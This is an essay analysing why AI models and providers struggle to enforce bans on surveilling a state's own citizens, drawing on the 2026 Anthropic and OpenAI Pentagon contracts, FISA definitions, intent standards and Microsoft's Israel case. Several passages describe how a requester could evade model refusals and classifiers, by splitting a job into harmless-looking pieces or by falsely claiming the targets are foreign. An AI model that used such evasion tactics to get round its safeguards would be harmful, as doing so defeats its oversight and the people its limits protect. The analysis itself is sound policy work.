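# Why AI systems cannot reliably enforce prohibitions that depend on a target's nationality

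## What a nationality-limited rule needs to know, and what an AI system can see

Several rules on government use of AI forbid an act only when a state does it to its own people. The best-known example is the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, which AI companies have written into contracts with the US military while still allowing foreign intelligence work. Whether such a ban applies depends on the target's nationality. An AI system seldom receives that information, and usually neither does the company that runs it.

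Suppose an analyst at a US intelligence agency uploads a million phone-location records that the agency bought from a data broker and asks an AI model to work out which devices belong to the same people. Each record has an advertising identifier (a code that a phone's operating system gives to apps), a time, a latitude and a longitude. If each phone leaves a hundred records a day, the data cover about 330 phones for a month. The model can make a fair attempt. Two devices that spend every night at one address and make the same commute probably have one owner. If one identifier disappears on the day another appears in the same bedroom, the owner has probably replaced their phone.

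The request is hypothetical, but agencies do buy such data. In January 2021, the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden in a memo that it paid another agency to buy smartphone location data. According to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), the data was not separated by country when the DIA received it.

Suppose the rule prohibits mass surveillance of Americans. Applying it requires knowing whether each of those 330 owners is an American, and the file has no column for that. The analyst may honestly not know either. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one worry at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that Claude could collect more about US persons than its user intended.

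A nationality-limited rule is a prohibition that applies only if the target belongs to a protected group defined by citizenship or legal status. The target is the person whose data the system processes, or on whom somebody acts, and is usually not part of the conversation. A conduct-based rule defines the forbidden act by its scale, method, input data or output, regardless of the target. One example is "Do not link bulk location records to individual people." The conversation contains most of the information needed to apply that rule, such as a million rows of location data and a request to identify the people behind the devices. Some information is missing, such as whether a court authorised the search or whether an agency is auditing the security of its own phones, but applying the rule does not require establishing anyone's citizenship.

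This became a practical question in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The government designated the company a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court ruled for Anthropic in August and that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September, a ruling Anthropic has since challenged.

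### Four things that "foreign" can mean

The word "foreign" causes much of the confusion here. An official who calls a target foreign may be referring to the person's citizenship, country of legal residence, or current location. A company that worries about foreign misuse is often referring to the nationality of the requester, the person or agency that gives the AI system its task.

Even in ordinary lives, citizenship, permanent residence and physical location don't always match. A software engineer from Pune who works in Columbus, Ohio, on an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled jobs, is an Indian citizen with no green card. A retired teacher from Columbus who has moved to Lisbon is a US citizen living in Portugal. A green-card holder visiting his parents in Manila is a citizen of the Philippines and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, but he is currently abroad. In the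 analyst's file, the engineer appears to be from the Midwest and the teacher appears to be Portuguese.

Location is the only one of these facts that the file records directly, and the DIA has sorted its data by it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says* reports that the vendor did not label the data as American or foreign, according to the memo, so the agency identified the US location points as they arrived and put them in a separate database. This method sorts people only indirectly, through where their phones were. A traveller who flies from Dallas to Frankfurt with her phone on would leave records in both the US and foreign data.

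Nor does a point abroad mean a foreign owner. The Office of Senator Heinrich's *Heinrich Reveals That Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data* describes a briefing in 2016 at which a government contractor showed senior officers what such data could do. He had followed phones from US bases that house special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for American and allied forces. Sorted by location, every record from the factory is foreign, though many of the phones presumably belonged to American soldiers. (Their earlier records, from the bases, are a strong hint. A whole track tells an analyst more than a point does, if the file happens to include the whole track.)

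The requester's nationality is much easier to establish than the target's, because the requester deals directly with the provider, the company that runs the model and can set rules and close accounts. The provider can ask for identity documents or incorporation papers, check which countries the payments and traffic come from, and cut the customer off if the answers don't fit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. A determined customer can get round such checks with a shell company or a reseller, but the provider still has someone to question and can still withdraw access.

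Contact with the requester also lets a provider correct its mistakes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and ran into refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that when Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A provider can't correct mistakes about a target this way, because she has no account, has sent no documents and probably doesn't know that the file exists. Asking for her passport would also reveal the surveillance.

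Knowing the requester does little to settle who the target is. The analyst works for the same American agency in the forbidden case, where the phones belong to families in Ohio, and in the permitted one, where they belong to militants in Syria. A provider can instead write a rule about the requester. OpenAI, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), says the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services under that contract. On a natural reading, this also covers the DIA. It would stop the analyst without anyone opening the file, but it would also stop the permitted work on Syria.

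### Who counts as a US person

American surveillance rules mostly protect "US persons", a class that includes more than citizens. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main statute on surveillance for national security, uses the term for citizens, lawful permanent residents, associations with a substantial number of members from those two groups, and companies incorporated in the United States. Organisations that are foreign powers are excluded. The engineer in Columbus is outside the definition, even if she has six years of American tax returns.

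She does get some protection from being in Ohio. Section 702 of FISA, which allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, forbids them from targeting anyone they know to be in the United States, whatever that person's status. But this protection depends on where she is, so she loses it while she is in Pune for a wedding. The teacher in Lisbon keeps hers, because Section 702 separately forbids targeting US persons abroad.

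The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, uses a different test. It protects "the people", and the leading case on who they are is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990). American drug agents, working with Mexican police, had searched two houses in Mexico without a US warrant. The owner was a Mexican citizen already under arrest in the United States. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion for the Court held that the Amendment did not apply to the search. He read "the people" to mean those who belong to the national community or have otherwise developed "sufficient connection" with the country, and he found that a few days in American custody against the man's will did not create that connection.

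By the same reasoning, the engineer is very probably protected, because she came by choice and has a job and a lease. Rehnquist accepted that foreigners acquire constitutional rights once they are in the country and have developed substantial connections with it. He left the question open for people in the country unlawfully, noting that the Court had assumed in a 1984 case, without deciding, that they were protected.

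Other federal rules define "US person" differently. A Justice Department regulation that restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to "countries of concern" counts any person in the United States as a US person. The regulation's text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes the example of a citizen of a country of concern who is in the United States. The engineer is therefore a US person under the rule that applies when a broker wants to sell her data abroad, even though she is a non-US person under the rules that apply when an American agency wants to read her messages.

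| Person | US person under FISA | Fourth Amendment | US person under the data-transfer rule | Where a location sort puts the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa, in Ohio | No | Very probably protected | Yes | US |
| US citizen living in Lisbon | Yes | Protected | Yes | Foreign |
| Green-card holder visiting Manila | Yes | Probably protected | Yes | Foreign |
| Person living in Ohio without legal status | No | Assumed in 1984, left open in 1990 | Yes | US |
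| Mexican citizen at home in Mexicali | No | Not protected | No | Foreign |

The choice of definition matters to anyone drafting an AI rule. OpenAI's contract bars domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and cites both the Fourth Amendment and FISA in the same sentence, which leaves it unclear whether the engineer is covered. A model could not settle this from her complete immigration file alone, because the answer depends on which definition the drafters meant.

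### Where somebody could stop the request

There are three places to enforce a rule against the analyst. The model can refuse. The provider can step in through classifiers (programs that scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse) and staff who review accounts. The agency can stop its own analyst through internal procedures.

The model works from what is in the conversation: its instructions, the file, the analyst's messages, and the results of any tools the agency has connected. If it has access to a database of passport holders, it can look people up once it has names. Without one, it can ask the analyst whose phones these are, but it has no independent way to check the answer. Refusal has one practical advantage, because the provider trains it into the model beforehand and it therefore remains in place on a classified network that the provider's staff can't access. The Washington appeals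 court gave weight to this kind of influence. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, the judges found it enough, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. But while training shapes how a model responds to a request like the analyst's, it can't supply the citizenship of 330 people in a file the agency bought last week.

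In an ordinary commercial deployment, the provider has more information than the model. It has the account's name, payment details and history, and can compare conversations, so it may notice that a customer has split one large job into many harmless-looking pieces. All of this information is about the requester and the conduct.

In classified deployments, the developer may not be able to see how its model is used. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a safeguard in Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but that the safeguard cannot intervene and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Anthropic also doesn't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign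 intelligence and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means of enforcing that distinction, and the court called the limit purely contractual.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that the company operates itself. It says that this setup, with classifiers it can update and security-cleared engineers on hand, lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. This is the company's own account of a contract from which it has published extracts. Even if the account is accurate in every detail, a classifier scanning the analyst's million rows would find the same identifiers, times and coordinates that the model found. OpenAI would see the request, which Anthropic could not, but would know no more than Anthropic about who owns the phones. A cleared engineer could ask where the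 file came from, but would have to take the agency's word for it.

The agency has by far the most information. It knows who sold the data and why the analyst wants it, its lawyers know which definition of US person applies, and it may be able to consult visa or passport records. It can also require human approval. At the DIA, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data*, staff needed approval from the general counsel, the oversight office and senior leadership before they could query the database of US locations. They had received it five times in the two and a half years before the 2021 memo. This looks like a working restraint, and it required nothing of any AI company, but it depended entirely on the agency it was meant to limit. Because it was based on location, it also would not have protected the teacher in Lisbon.

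Official records don't fully solve this problem either. An advertising identifier doesn't contain its owner's name, so the agency has to identify the owner before it can look up their citizenship. For a file of this kind, that means identifying everyone in it, which is much of what the rule was supposed to prevent for the Americans.

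## The case for prohibitions that protect a state's own people

Supporters of a nationality-limited rule can grant that it is hard to apply and still think it the right rule. They argue that a state has far more power over its own people than over foreigners. The US government can audit a family in Ohio, arrest them, search their house and cut off their benefits, but it can do very little of this to a family in Jakarta. If an agency has a record of where every Ohioan sleeps, worships and protests, officials can use it against the people who are supposed to be able to vote them out. An equally detailed file on Jakarta would also be objectionable, but it would not give officials this power over their own voters.

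In its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI makes a similar case more formally. It argues that states generally recognise a need to gather foreign intelligence, whereas mass surveillance at home can undermine the institutions and public trust that democratic accountability depends on. This harm is political, so supporters of the rule can accept that a man in Syria whose phone reveals his position to an air force may suffer far worse than anyone in Ohio. They would protect him, if at all, through separate rules on the use of force.

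AI makes the problem more urgent because it reduces the labor that surveillance requires. In Anthropic's statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless alone, but powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. Where such surveillance is legal, he argued, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic's ban would therefore forbid some things that current law permits. The company intended this, and the Pentagon objected to it.

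The same statement supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Tracking the phones of militants in Syria is bulk surveillance in the ordinary sense, and an elected government has ordinary reasons for doing it. A ban that applied regardless of nationality would block that work too. Amodei added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim is some evidence that the narrow rule hardly hindered the military. A rule that also covered foreigners would probably hinder it much more.

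The argument doesn't fully support drawing the line at nationality. If the danger is a government's power over people within its reach, the engineer from Pune who works in Columbus needs protection as much as her neighbours do. The retired teacher in Lisbon has a weaker claim, although she can still vote. OpenAI's principles follow this logic and define domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction", which covers the engineer whatever her nationality. The company's Pentagon contract, however, protects "U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the principles apply to its existing military work and that the contract's restrictions are consistent with them. But if the contract takes its definition from FISA, it doesn't cover the engineer, even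 though the principles do.

### Wittes's narrower ban

In *The Situation*, Benjamin Wittes (2026), who edits the national security law publication Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. But he thought the company's red line on surveillance needed revision, partly because "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. He would bar Claude from covertly gathering intelligence without a warrant or other legal process when the intent is to collect bulk data on a large number of American nationals. The ban would cover communications and other data, such as satellite imagery, and would apply even where the collection was legal.

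Wittes first considered a neater rule that would let Claude take part only in collection that Congress had authorised by statute. Claude could then help with surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, but not under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs much intelligence work outside FISA. He rejected it because FISA mostly covers communications, so a government that secretly built a DNA database of Americans overseas would not violate Section 702.

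Wittes's own version has a large gap of a different kind, because it counts only the acquisition of data as surveillance and so leaves Claude free to analyse whatever the government already holds. There is a decent reason to allow this analysis, since the military might have a dataset of where Americans live in an area it is thinking of bombing, and a ban on analysing it could get those people killed. But Amodei's complaint was about assembling purchased records, which is a form of analysis. Under Wittes's definition, Claude could process the analyst's million phone records even if every phone belonged to a family in Ohio, because the agency had bought the records before Claude saw them.

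If the agency instead had Claude buy the records, whether the ban applied would depend on what the agency intended to collect. On a strict reading, the ban also wouldn't cover the green-card holder in Manila, because a lawful permanent resident is a US person but usually not a US national. Wittes concedes that his rule wouldn't stop immigration agents from using Claude to find migrants. He answers that Anthropic should not sell to the immigration agency, which is a rule about the requester.

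### The OpenAI contract

The OpenAI contract is the fullest public example of a nationality-limited rule for AI. The extract that OpenAI published on 28 February 2026 lets the Department of War use the company's system for "all lawful purposes". When intelligence work involves private information, the Department must comply with a list of authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The nationality limit forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides.

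Critics soon noticed that data for sale might not count as private. The first text would have let the Pentagon obtain location histories, browsing records and financial data from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the renegotiation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reopened talks with the Pentagon, and on 2 March the company published two more clauses. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through commercially acquired personal or identifiable information. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

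The second clause was an improvement because it names the kind of data in the analyst's file. OpenAI's staff had previously relied on the law to prevent analysis of such data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* recounts that Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, claimed the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, although the DIA's 2021 memo to Senator Wyden had described purchases of such data.

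The references to existing law raise two further problems. One critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the published text would stop the government from changing the policies it cites. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. In the February extract, though, only the directive on autonomous weapons carries the date of a particular version. The surveillance clause cites statutes by name and refers to "applicable" directives, which could easily mean whichever ones apply later. (Unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.)

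The foreign intelligence purpose requirement may also be easy to meet. Just Security points out that the Trump administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which creates openings to investigate Americans with even a thin connection to them. An analyst who studies a protest group in Portland because of such a connection can truthfully state a foreign intelligence purpose.

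OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the text. It deploys its models only in the cloud and keeps what it calls full discretion over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model. It does not supply versions without guardrails or put models on the military's own devices, and cleared safety researchers take part alongside the engineers. OpenAI says these controls let it verify independently that its red lines are respected. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement law, thinks they may constrain the military more in practice than the written limits Anthropic asked for.

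What the classifiers can enforce depends on whether OpenAI may refuse a lawful request. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides cared so much about the words "all lawful use" because they believed the phrase would make it illegal to build a safety stack that refuses legal and otherwise safe requests. If they were right, the classifiers can enforce only what the law and the written clauses already forbid. Sam Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a Pentagon demand for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that The Intercept obtained by lawsuit. OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then told The Intercept within hours to disregard the confirmation.

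OpenAI now also claims a smaller role for itself. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, it says that it does not and should not oversee the government, and that decisions about whether official conduct is lawful belong to authorised agencies and oversight bodies. This does not flatly contradict the February claim, because OpenAI may still monitor its own product. But to declare a breach of the March clauses, it would have to conclude that officials had deliberately spied on Americans, and it now says that judgments close to this one belong to others.

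Outsiders still can't check most of this against the full contract. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), another article based on the same lawsuit, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, including one on OpenAI's classified deployment.

The exclusion of the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies is also in doubt. OpenAI says that serving them would need a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*) that he did not believe the provision was in the contract, because it would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence analysis, such as for the war against Iran. (Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds.) Jake Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department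 of Defense*, considers the exclusion meaningful but asks what stops an excluded agency from having another part of the Department run the job. For example, a DIA analyst could email a file to a colleague in an Army command.

As of June 2026, OpenAI's page on the agreement showed no amendment after 2 March, and neither side appears to have announced a deal covering the NSA. Defense One (2026) reported in August that an NSA official had spoken of many conversations in the industry, especially among frontier model companies, but had not named the companies or the models his agency uses. Because the NSA is so secretive, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no deal exists.

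### What "intentionally" does when nobody knows

Without its adverb, the first March clause would prohibit using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. Whether the analyst has broken that rule would then depend partly on whose phones are in the file. If forty of the 330 owners are Americans in Ohio, he has put them under surveillance, whatever he believed.

Restoring "intentionally" to the prohibition makes a breach depend on what the analyst was trying to do. An analyst who surveils forty Americans while searching for militants has arguably not done so intentionally. One who doesn't know who owns the phones has an even stronger defense. He also has a reason not to find out, because learning the owners' nationality could make his next query a breach.

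Lawyers commonly rank states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence, and "intentionally" usually falls near the top. A court might interpret it broadly enough to cover results a person is practically certain to cause. That broader reading matters a lot for bulk data, because an analyst can know almost nothing about each person but a lot about the group.

Suppose the phones come from Frankfurt and each owner has, independently, a 1% chance of being American. For any single phone, the analyst can fairly say that the owner is almost certainly foreign. The chance that the file contains at least one American is

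$$1 - 0.99^{330} \approx 0.96.$$

So he is about 96% sure that he will process some American's data, but he cannot say whose. That figure assumes the phones are independent, and the true one could be well below 96% because Americans abroad often cluster, as soldiers in a unit do. If each phone's chance of being an American's stays at 1%, clustering makes a file with no Americans more likely. The published clauses do not settle whether near-certainty that a file includes Americans counts as intention towards them.

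Intelligence agencies call what happens to those Americans incidental collection, which means gathering protected people's data while targeting someone else. As The Intercept explains, "incidental" here means secondary, not accidental. The agency expects to collect the Americans' data and claims a legal right to do so because the Americans were not the target. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of the users were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, and arguably none of that collection was "intentional" or "deliberate."

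EFF objects to "intentionally" because the government has insisted for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally. Jessica Tillipman thought the March text was better than the February one but said that the adverb left the government a very large loophole. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept much the same thing. This suspicion has some history. In March 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He answered no and then added "not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

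Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, argues more broadly that by tying its red lines to Executive Order 12333 and the other authorities, OpenAI has adopted the intelligence community's definitions, which give common English words special meanings. The most important of these words for AI is "surveillance." According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that it covers only the collection of data. Under that definition, an official who deliberately searches an existing database for a named American is not surveilling her. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word to a language model that builds dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

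The second March clause may answer part of this objection, because it mentions the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. But it prohibits that use only as a form of deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published text does not define these terms. A lawyer for the Department could argue that tracking and monitoring continue over time, so asking once who visited a particular mosque in Tulsa is neither. That argument might well fail, but nobody outside the two parties can predict this with much confidence.

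### A fair rule for facts nobody has

Supporters of the wording have a good defense of its intent test. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for facts they could not have known, and an analyst who takes every sensible precaution will still sometimes process the Lisbon teacher's data. Without a test of what the analyst knew or intended, he would violate a ban on processing Americans' data about 96% of the time with the Frankfurt file. A careful agency would then stop using AI on bulk data altogether, which amounts to the general ban that a nationality limit was supposed to avoid.

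The reply is weaker for a contract than for a criminal statute. Breach of contract usually doesn't depend on fault, so a builder who finishes three months late is normally in breach however hard he tried. The parties could have agreed that the Department would bear the risk of mistakes, with a modest consequence such as deleting the results. The adverb affects whether there is a breach, which is a separate question from what OpenAI could do about one.

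The reply also covers only the facts about the phones that the analyst cannot find out, and some facts are missing only because nobody asked. The analyst can ask the broker which apps supplied the records and where people use them. He can also remove the points inside the United States, as the DIA did with its own data. An intent standard treats an analyst who skips these steps the same as one who takes them carefully and, by bad luck, still gets a file that includes Americans.

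A recklessness standard would separate some of these cases. A person is reckless if he knowingly takes a substantial risk without adequate justification. The buyer of the prayer-app data would have to explain why the purchase justified exposing perhaps a million Americans. The justification requirement is weak, however, because the Department would cite national security and OpenAI would be badly placed to disagree. The standard also wouldn't cover an analyst who never thinks about nationality, because he isn't aware of the risk.

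A duty to inquire covers this requester. The contract could require requesters to carry out and record certain checks before uploading bulk data, and could treat a skipped check as a breach regardless of what the requester believed. The table is based on a contract that keeps its ban on intentional surveillance and adds either a recklessness standard or this duty.

| What the analyst knew and did | Intent only | Recklessness added | Duty to inquire added |
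|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the phones were Ohio families' and wanted their movements | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Wanted militants, expected some Americans, did the checks | Probably no breach | Depends on the justification | No breach |
| Suspected many Americans and avoided checking | Probably no breach, though courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge | Breach, unless justified | Breach |
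| Never thought about nationality and did not check | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Checked carefully and got it wrong | No breach | Usually no breach | No breach |

The duty to inquire is also the easiest of these standards for an AI system to apply. A model has no access to an analyst's intentions unless he types them, and a prompt such as "group these devices by owner" doesn't reveal whom he is targeting. But the model can require the record of the checks before it starts, and a provider with access to the logs can later see whether the record was there. Someone could forge the record, but writing down something false is a bigger step than failing to inquire.

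US agencies already work under targeting procedures that require such inquiries, and their record of errors is a fair guide to how well checks can work. For the phone file, location checks would still miss the teacher in Lisbon, and tracing each phone's earlier movements would itself involve a good deal of surveillance.

Some phones will remain unidentified after any reasonable effort, so the contract would also need a presumption rule for people whose nationality is unknown. If the rule presumes that they are American, the analyst may have to throw away most of the file. If it presumes that they are foreign, the duty protects only the Americans whom the checks identify.

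Such a duty might read, "Do not upload phone-location records until you have removed every point inside the United States and recorded how you did it." A model could apply most of this rule without knowing anyone's citizenship.

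## The case for prohibitions on conduct, whoever the target is

An instruction to remove the American location points from a file before uploading it concerns what the analyst does with the data. Supporters of a conduct-based rule would write the whole prohibition in terms of what the analyst does and leave nationality out. Under a ban on linking bulk location records to individual people, the model should refuse the analyst's request whether the phones were in Ohio, Frankfurt or Syria.

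This rule depends on facts the analyst has to supply, because he cannot get a result without giving the model the location records and telling it what output he wants. He could leave out the phone owners' nationality and still get the same result. A transport planner could upload the same million rows and ask how many phones cross a bridge each hour, which the rule would allow because the output is a count. The analyst can still disguise the job, for instance by splitting it into small pieces, and researchers have begun to test how well models recognise surveillance.

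A dishonest analyst also gains nothing by lying about nationality if the rule prohibits the conduct itself, whereas under a nationality-limited rule he could turn a refusal into help just by typing "All of these devices belong to foreigners." To get around the conduct-based rule, he would have to lie about the job, perhaps by claiming that the devices' owners are volunteers in a traffic study. A real study has consent forms and a director, and the provider can ask for both.

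A conduct-based rule needs no presumption about people whose nationality is unknown. In the Frankfurt file, presuming that unidentified owners are foreign exposes about three Americans on average, while presuming that they are American keeps the agency from studying about 327 phones it was allowed to study. A conduct-based rule covers all 330 phones, and it covers the engineer from Pune no matter which definition of US person the drafters meant. However, the agency loses the intelligence it could have gained from the file.

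A rule that prohibits conduct whoever the target is is also easier to test. The provider's staff can write thousands of requests, decide from the text of each whether the rule forbids it, and count how often the model agrees. With a nationality-limited rule, many realistic requests would not contain enough information to decide. An auditor reading the logs a year later would have the same trouble.

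A company that sells to many governments has a further reason to prohibit conduct regardless of the target. A ban on surveilling Americans does not protect a German whose own government runs the model on her messages. The company could forbid each government to surveil "its own people", but it would then need a different definition for each customer. Anthropic avoided this problem when it banned the use of its products to find material for governments to censor. According to *Updating our Usage Policy*, the ban applies in every country where Anthropic permits its products.

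Equal protection can also be defended on moral grounds, because a woman's interest in keeping strangers from tracking where she sleeps, where she prays and when she sees a doctor doesn't depend on her nationality. Germany's Constitutional Court has accepted a version of this principle for foreigners whom German intelligence monitors abroad. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, holds companies to international human rights standards even when their conduct is legally defensible. Someone who accepts equal protection can agree that a government does more damage to democracy when it spies on its own voters, and still hold that spying on foreigners wrongs them seriously enough to be prohibited.

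### Existing rules and the conditions in them

AI companies already forbid ordinary customers from conducting many kinds of surveillance, whoever the target is. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from acting to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". (The newest version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on the document-tracking service ConductAtlas.) This includes monitoring location, movements, communications and associations, and extends to "analysis of previously collected data". So, unlike Wittes's ban, the clause applies to the phone file even though the agency bought the records before the analyst opened Claude.

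Consent, like nationality, is a fact about the target, but a model can guess it more safely. For a bulk file of strangers, the model can presume that consent is missing and will nearly always be right. Where people have consented, the requester can usually produce a record of it. The data broker may argue that every phone owner tapped "allow" when a weather app asked for their location. Anthropic does exempt tracking that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps, but people who share their location to get a forecast have not, in any ordinary sense, agreed to be studied by the DIA.

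Anthropic has not always worded the condition the same way. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids monitoring people "without notification or consent", and an agency might claim to meet that condition by publishing a notice. Another clause in the main policy bars users from unmasking anonymous people or compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". That clause depends on the requester's purpose, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the word "intentionally" in the Pentagon contract.

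OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, bar attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". "Their" most naturally refers to the individuals, so this ban also depends on consent. People could also dispute whether "private or sensitive" covers data that anyone can buy. But OpenAI also bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", such as a camera system that names passers-by, and that clause has no exception for consent, nationality or purpose.

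Several items on OpenAI's list closely resemble the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* summarises some of these for customers, including the bans on building face-recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV, and on predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The conditions "untargeted" and "solely" both describe the method. Because OpenAI has put similar bans in its general policies, a customer in Texas has to follow them too.

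None of the Act's prohibitions depends on the target's citizenship. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A European intelligence service with its own system may therefore be exempt from the ban on scraped face databases that applies to the police. This exclusion depends on the requester and the purpose. It is fairly easy to apply, but it exempts the main agencies that a rule on intelligence work is meant to cover.

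The fourteenth recital of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), part of its explanatory preamble, states that the protection should apply to people "whatever their nationality or place of residence". An Indian engineer on holiday in Lisbon has the same rights against a Portuguese data broker as American and Portuguese residents of the city. The regulation allows organisations to process personal data on any of six legal grounds, including consent, so it is not a flat prohibition. It does not cover national security, and a separate directive covers the police.

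The broadest commitment from an AI company may be in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists "persecution or mass surveillance" among the harms that its models should never facilitate, and commits to this "across all deployments". The commitment has no nationality limit, but no definition of mass surveillance accompanies it. It is also not quite an instruction to the model, since it appears in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such commitments as going beyond measurable behavior to training intent and limits on deployment.

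Taken literally, the Model Spec prohibits more than the Pentagon contract that followed four months later, because it would also forbid mass surveillance of people in Jakarta. OpenAI's July 2026 principles rule out only domestic mass surveillance, which suggests that the company now prefers the narrower prohibition.

Both companies' usage policies also allow exceptions for the customers with the most power to surveil. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and it may grant exceptions case by case. An approved agency must still respect the ban on mass domestic surveillance. An intelligence agency may therefore negotiate a rule that depends on nationality or jurisdiction, while a marketing firm faces one based on conduct.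 This makes the published clauses weak evidence of how a conduct-based rule would work inside an intelligence agency.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has applied a conduct-based rule to a foreign government's surveillance of people who were mostly not its citizens. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief following reports that Azure quietly powered military* summarises the findings. Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, had reportedly stored calls from Gaza and the West Bank since 2022. Its system captured millions of mobile calls a day and let officers replay and analyse them. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

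Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. In September, its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He cited the principle that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". He wrote that Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades, and that its standard terms of service contained the same prohibition.

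A rule that protected only Israelis would not have applied to this system, except perhaps when an Israeli was on the other end of a call. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which covers people within a government's jurisdiction, Microsoft would have had to decide whether Gaza and the West Bank are within Israel's jurisdiction, which lawyers have argued about for decades.

Whether a caller is a civilian is still a fact about the target, and for a single caller it could be as hard to establish as citizenship. But a system that records millions of calls a day from two territories is bound to record mostly civilians, so nobody needs to establish each caller's status.

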